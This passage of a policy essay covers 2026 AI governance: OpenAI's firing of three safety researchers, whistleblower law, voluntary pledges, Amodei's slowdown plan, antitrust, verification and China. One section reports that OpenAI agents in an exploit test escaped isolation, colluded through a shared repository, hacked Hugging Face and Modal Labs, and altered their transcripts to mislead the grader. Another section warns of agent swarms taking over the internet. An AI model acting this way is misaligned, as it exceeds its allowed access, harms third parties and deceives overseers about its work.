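Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew a quicker response. He warned publicly that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days the leaders of several large AI companies called for slower development, and senators were debating whether to require developers to take reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). His warning came soon after a damning report on the Hugging Face hack, so it might have had much less effect at a quieter time.

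### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety teams, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for the kind of slowdown the July statement described. Korbak and Balesni were known for their work on detecting signs of misbehaviour by monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer.

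Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid model designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and helped write a similar one. He says that he had permission to discuss the matter with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from what he sent.

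OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let METR, the outside evaluator, investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak argued internally that METR was not getting enough access, while the vice president in charge of safety research wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. All three deny sharing confidential information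 with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

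OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three published on 8 October. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). It has not publicly identified the information involved. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

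The known facts fit both accounts. Disappearing messages would help someone hide a leak, but Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and once they are gone, neither side can easily prove what they contained. The dismissals followed both a leak and months of criticism, so the timing doesn't settle the matter either. Before his dismissal, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). This supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated dissent, at least until then.

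Wang's case is the hardest to understand from the outside. She says OpenAI dismissed her over the executive's email, but a spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. Either Wang misunderstood the reason or OpenAI has another it has not made public.

The three warned in their letter that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, and they asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors.

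The agreements give the assessors less access than Altman seemed to promise in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will first examine a single large training run, which is narrower than what METR had proposed. Another assessor, Apollo Research, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

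There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. But it means that an employee who risks telling an assessor about a hidden failure cannot be sure the public will ever hear of it. All three dismissed researchers objected to the terms.

### Whether staff are afraid to speak

Most evidence that OpenAI's staff have become more afraid comes from people the company dismissed, who say they heard it from former colleagues. They are in a good position to know, but they also have an interest in making the claim. A better test would compare how many concerns employees raised, and how often they talked to outside evaluators, before and after October.

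Even those figures would be easy to misread. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied nursing teams in two hospitals and expected the better-led teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs. Their recorded error rates were higher, which she concluded was because their nurses were more willing to report errors. Similarly, an AI company whose staff report hardly any concerns may have a safe product, or its staff may be afraid to speak up. An anonymous survey, run every year by an outside body, could help show which is true.

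### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier AI developers when they report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who spots a danger would have to rely on other laws.

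The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal an AI system, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger".

| Disclosure | SB 53 | Federal bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
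| A safety researcher tells the government about a flaw that could kill 100 people | Covered | Covered if the company has not responded appropriately |
| The same researcher reports a flaw that could injure 20 people, and no law has been broken | Not covered | Covered if the company has not responded appropriately |
| A contractor reports that a model would be easy to steal | Not covered | Covered |
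| An employee warns a newspaper | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the bill, a whistleblower who wins a case could get their job back and double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). AIWI, an AI whistleblower protection group, wants Congress to let courts intervene earlier, as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. It also wants an explicit ban on using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports, and protection for whistleblowers who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Without that last change, the bill would not protect public warnings like Kokotajlo's and Coxon's.

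Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it without a formal vote. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes by early January, the new Congress will have to start again. Another House bill could replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The effect on whistleblowers would depend on what protections the federal rules included.

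Korbak and Balesni say they lost their jobs over contact with METR and Redwood. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly covers such contact, because METR and Redwood are private organisations, not government agencies. Both measures can cover reports to managers about a serious enough danger, so they may protect the researchers' internal warnings. The researchers would still have to show that those warnings contributed to their dismissal. Under SB 53, once an employee has shown this, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

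The main difficulty for employees who object is often proving retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch she considered risky. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

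### What a professional body could add

A professional body could help employees before anyone loses a job. It could publish a standard rule on what developers may tell outside evaluators and through which channels, so that staff need not rely on each company's changing customs. It could also give confidential advice to employees who are unsure whether a danger is serious enough to report. A duty to report certain failures would help an employee resist a manager who wanted silence, much as Sharma's malpractice rule would.

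It could also investigate a disputed dismissal in private. In the OpenAI case, investigators sworn to secrecy could read the company's evidence and question Greenblatt and the three researchers. They could then report whether anyone had leaked secrets, without disclosing what the secrets were. At present, OpenAI says a public back-and-forth would not be productive, and outsiders have to decide whom to trust.

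The body would need a legal right to demand a company's records. The Dutch bankers' disciplinary system shows that it is hard to work without one. The body would also have to be willing to punish researchers who had leaked secrets, or companies would have little reason to accept its findings when it cleared someone.

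## Joint pledges by AI companies and governments, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, campaigners asked every laboratory to stop at the same time. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 instead wanted governments to help prepare for a slowdown.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Other research and the sale of existing products could continue, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The total later passed 30,000.

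No laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them, because executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". In July Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, with two months of the proposed pause left. This did not break the letter's terms, since xAI had no model near the level of GPT-4, but signing had evidently not made him want to stay out of the race.

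Sam Altman of OpenAI had not signed, but in May he and other industry leaders signed a different text, a single sentence that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Meyer, 2023). Signing it did not require them to change their plans.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but the letter's organisers also wanted the laboratories to use the six months to agree on shared safety rules and independent audits. The companies could have started that work with the models they had, and they were still doing it in late 2026.

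### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more companies joined in September. They promised to make sure their products were safe before release, to protect their models from theft and to earn the public's trust. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues.

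*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies (including one that joined the commitments later) against detailed criteria, using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Two years after the first companies promised to earn public trust, outsiders could not confirm about half of what they were looking for. A company that scored zero on security may still have had adequate precautions and kept them secret from researchers as well as thieves. A high score is not evidence that the promise changed anything, since OpenAI might have published the same information without it.

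At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, went further than earlier pledges. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. On paper, companies in both the United States and China had accepted a pause-and-evaluate norm.

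Under the Seoul commitments, each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to stop training with a conditional one. The new policy was hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording, but the other signatories had no way to hold Anthropic to that wording.

### The export order and the Hugging Face breach

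In June 2026 the American government restricted access to advanced AI models, which voluntary promises had not done. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes' warning and received no specifics, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because they found that it had similar capabilities.

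A government can therefore take a leading model off the market within hours, and can treat a rival's comparable model in a similar way. But the order restricted access, not training, so Anthropic could keep working on its next model while its customers waited. If officials really gave no specifics, other developers could not learn from the case what to do differently.

The breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, began with ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found they could communicate through a software repository their test environments shared. They worked together to break into Hugging Face, where they expected to find some of the answers. They then altered the transcripts of their actions to mislead the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI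 Cartel*. Axios reported that they also hacked into a second company, Modal Labs. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models had escaped their test environments.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

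His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

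According to Parekh's (2026) *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all agreed in public by that night. They did not all agree to the same thing. Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. His suggestion would leave the race between laboratories largely intact.

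President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### The White House Accord

Two weeks later Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each took on four duties:

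- to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and to make sure they do not hack into other systems
- to give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- to put an independent committee of the board in charge of the process and of fixing any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accepted that turning the duties into law might eventually make sense. They promised to meet regularly to work out standards but, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

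On 3 December the White House added deadlines. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027. This order is awkward because the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

The dates make the accord easier to test than the commitments of 2023, since a company either has an auditor in January or doesn't. But hiring an auditor costs little compared with holding back a model that fails an audit, which the accord does not require. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank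 that ignores them.

### The November plan and its critics

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, asks Congress for such powers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises the proposals. Developers would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Evaluators would work inside every leading company, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. The newest proposal is a speed limit, under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

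The wait would slow companies more as AI research got faster, so it would restrain them most if progress began to run away. If a company needs 120 days of work with its newest model to produce a much stronger one, it can produce about three generations a year. With a 75-day wait before each round, it would produce about two, ignoring whatever older models achieve during the wait. If AI later cut the work to 30 days, the company could produce twelve generations a year without the wait but only three or four with it.

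The law would need to define "much stronger" by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. If it compared each model with the previous version, a company that made small improvements every week might never trigger the wait, even though its model would be far more capable after a year.

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He had made his case in a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were far enough ahead to slow down whenever they liked, so they should "go ahead" and stop asking for permission. He suspected them of wanting rules for competitors who were nowhere near the frontier. They also had selfish reasons for caution, since customers dislike unpredictable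 models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge lawsuits.

Sacks is right that neither company needs permission to slow down, and Anthropic has since delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. His argument is weaker on how long they could wait without losing ground, because two companies that lead everyone else still compete with each other.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also opposed a slowdown. His company has more to lose from a slowdown than almost anyone, because it sells the chips on which most AI runs. According to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Huang, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg raised concerns with Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator, and the plan stalled. Musk's involvement makes his support for Amodei's first essay seem less significant.

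Smaller companies had a different worry. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology. Audits and evaluators cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a billion, so they are a heavier burden for a small one. A revenue threshold like New York's would address much of this concern, but a company might develop a dangerous capability before its revenue reached the threshold.

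Critics on the other side thought Amodei had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Karpf had noted in September that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down together might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms, but they condemn some kinds regardless of the reasons for them, including agreements between competitors to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since the companies would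 be agreeing not to develop and release products.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The table shows his view of the legal risk alongside the likely effect on the race.

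| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Effect on rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each company decides for itself whether to stop | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything | Rivals remain free to continue |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Medium, because one company's failed test still halts another's work | Rivals stop if they have signed |
| The companies sign an agreement with each other | High | Rivals stop if they have signed |
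| A law requires developers to stop | Very low, because they are obeying the law | All developers under that law stop |

Features such as firm commitments, notification and consequences for cheating would make a joint pause work, but they would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

Companies could not count on safety as a defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, which it defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. A court might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

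Within days of Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. The case may fail, because publicly agreeing with a competitor's essay falls far short of a contract, but it still gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives to say less. Sacks had told the companies to stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption, and in the same post he advised them to agree not to build superintelligence, which is the kind of agreement the plaintiffs say is illegal.

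Officials have shown little enthusiasm for the "narrow waiver" Amodei requested for certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without a waiver. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division invited AI labs to bring him specific concerns.

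Antitrust law may treat sharing safety information differently from agreeing to slow down. A 2014 policy statement lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, and telling a rival how an agent escaped from a test environment is similar. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a slowdown would require.

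A statute would remove most of the problem. Members of both parties introduced the Frontier Act in the House in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes such laws more likely to pass, but Trump can veto them.

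### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Arms control treaties have usually applied only to things the parties could observe. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses this history to argue against Amodei, who had offered the American–Soviet limits on missiles as an example to follow. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot distinguish a data centre that is training a new model from one that is answering users' questions.

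Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure AI progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty bans any training run above 10²⁶ operations and that one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. In 100 days, one chip performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ operations, so reaching the limit in that time would take around 11,600 chips. That many chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, and inspectors could trace them from the factories that made them.

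However, the limit would weaken as methods improved. A developer gets three times as much out of each unit of computing power in a normal year, according to an example in Anthropic's safety policy. At that rate, a cheat could train an equally capable model with about 3,900 chips after one year and 1,300 after two. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, and a few people can do that research with very little equipment.

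Embedded evaluators could see much that satellites can't. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement governs which model a company's researchers use and when, so someone with an employee's access could check compliance in the company's logs. This makes Amodei's first step a sensible condition for his second. Such checks work only if evaluators get full access and may report what they find, and METR's experience at Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that companies will resist both. The checks also won't cover Chinese laboratories unless those laboratories admit evaluators whom Americans trust.

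### China

Amodei's first essay asked the United States to seek China's cooperation and to keep China from buying the best chips. Chinese officials responded mainly to the second request. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

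Chinese leaders say they fear AI too. A senior security official warned of the risks from advanced foreign systems and accused "certain nations" of using their lead to hold back innovation elsewhere. President Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI. These statements neither commit China to slowing down nor rule it out. The US government has not offered China an agreement to do so, so Americans who say that China would never join one are making an untested prediction.

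The two governments have started on something much smaller. Around Xi's state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and Amodei welcomed this in his second essay. His first essay described four levels of agreement, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. A hotline doesn't slow either side's AI development, but both may take the danger more seriously if they hear about each other's accidents. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a weaker state stops trying to overtake a cautious leader once it fears a disaster enough.

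Chip controls are supposed to keep the leader far enough ahead to be cautious. The best recent evidence that they work comes from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

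This is a forecast, and a company hurt by a rule has reason to exaggerate the damage. On the other hand, the United States has restricted chip sales since 2022, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* still puts Chinese laboratories only months behind. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese laboratories would be without the controls, and until November they could rent the chips abroad.

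Chinese developers could also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this in "aggressive, malicious" ways. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, American restraint would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy.

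Huang draws the opposite conclusion about chips. According to The American Conservative's *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang*, he told the Senate on 3 December that he wanted the world to depend on Nvidia and that selling inferior chips to China helped achieve this. He added that more sales would raise more tax revenue for the American military. But a country that depends on foreign chips can still use them to catch up, and Nvidia profits from the sale either way.

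### The case for continuing to race

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic makes a similar argument about careless companies, saying that if somebody is going to build the technology anyway, it is better for a careful developer to lead. The leader can also set an example. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in adopting those practices.

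There is some evidence that AI companies follow each other's safety practices. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, though on narrower terms. Competitors' choices can also lower standards. Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training partly because its competitors had not made the same one.

The trouble with the argument is that every developer can use it. Felstead points out that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than the rest, and so conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be right, and a company that stands to earn billions from leading is a poor judge of whether it is more careful than the others.

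Delaying AI would also delay any cures it might bring. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI will eventually halve the deaths from diseases that kill 10 million people a year, each year of delay means 5 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would still save more lives than were lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than one in 1,600. Amodei said last year that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). For anyone who believes that, even a slight improvement in the odds would justify the wait.

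That calculation favours delay only if the delay makes AI safer. If a reckless developer took the lead during a year's delay, the risk could rise instead. The calculation may also overestimate the harm from waiting, because medical researchers could keep using existing models while companies held back the next ones.

When he signed the accord, Trump described AI competition as a contest between nations, saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is more asserted than shown. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would overcome an opponent's factories,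 energy and alliances. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these, nobody should assume that the country that built it would still control it.

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions. If American companies are months ahead of Chinese ones, they could jointly delay for longer than Anthropic's six weeks without losing first place to China. At present, each has to weigh any delay against its much smaller lead over the other American companies.
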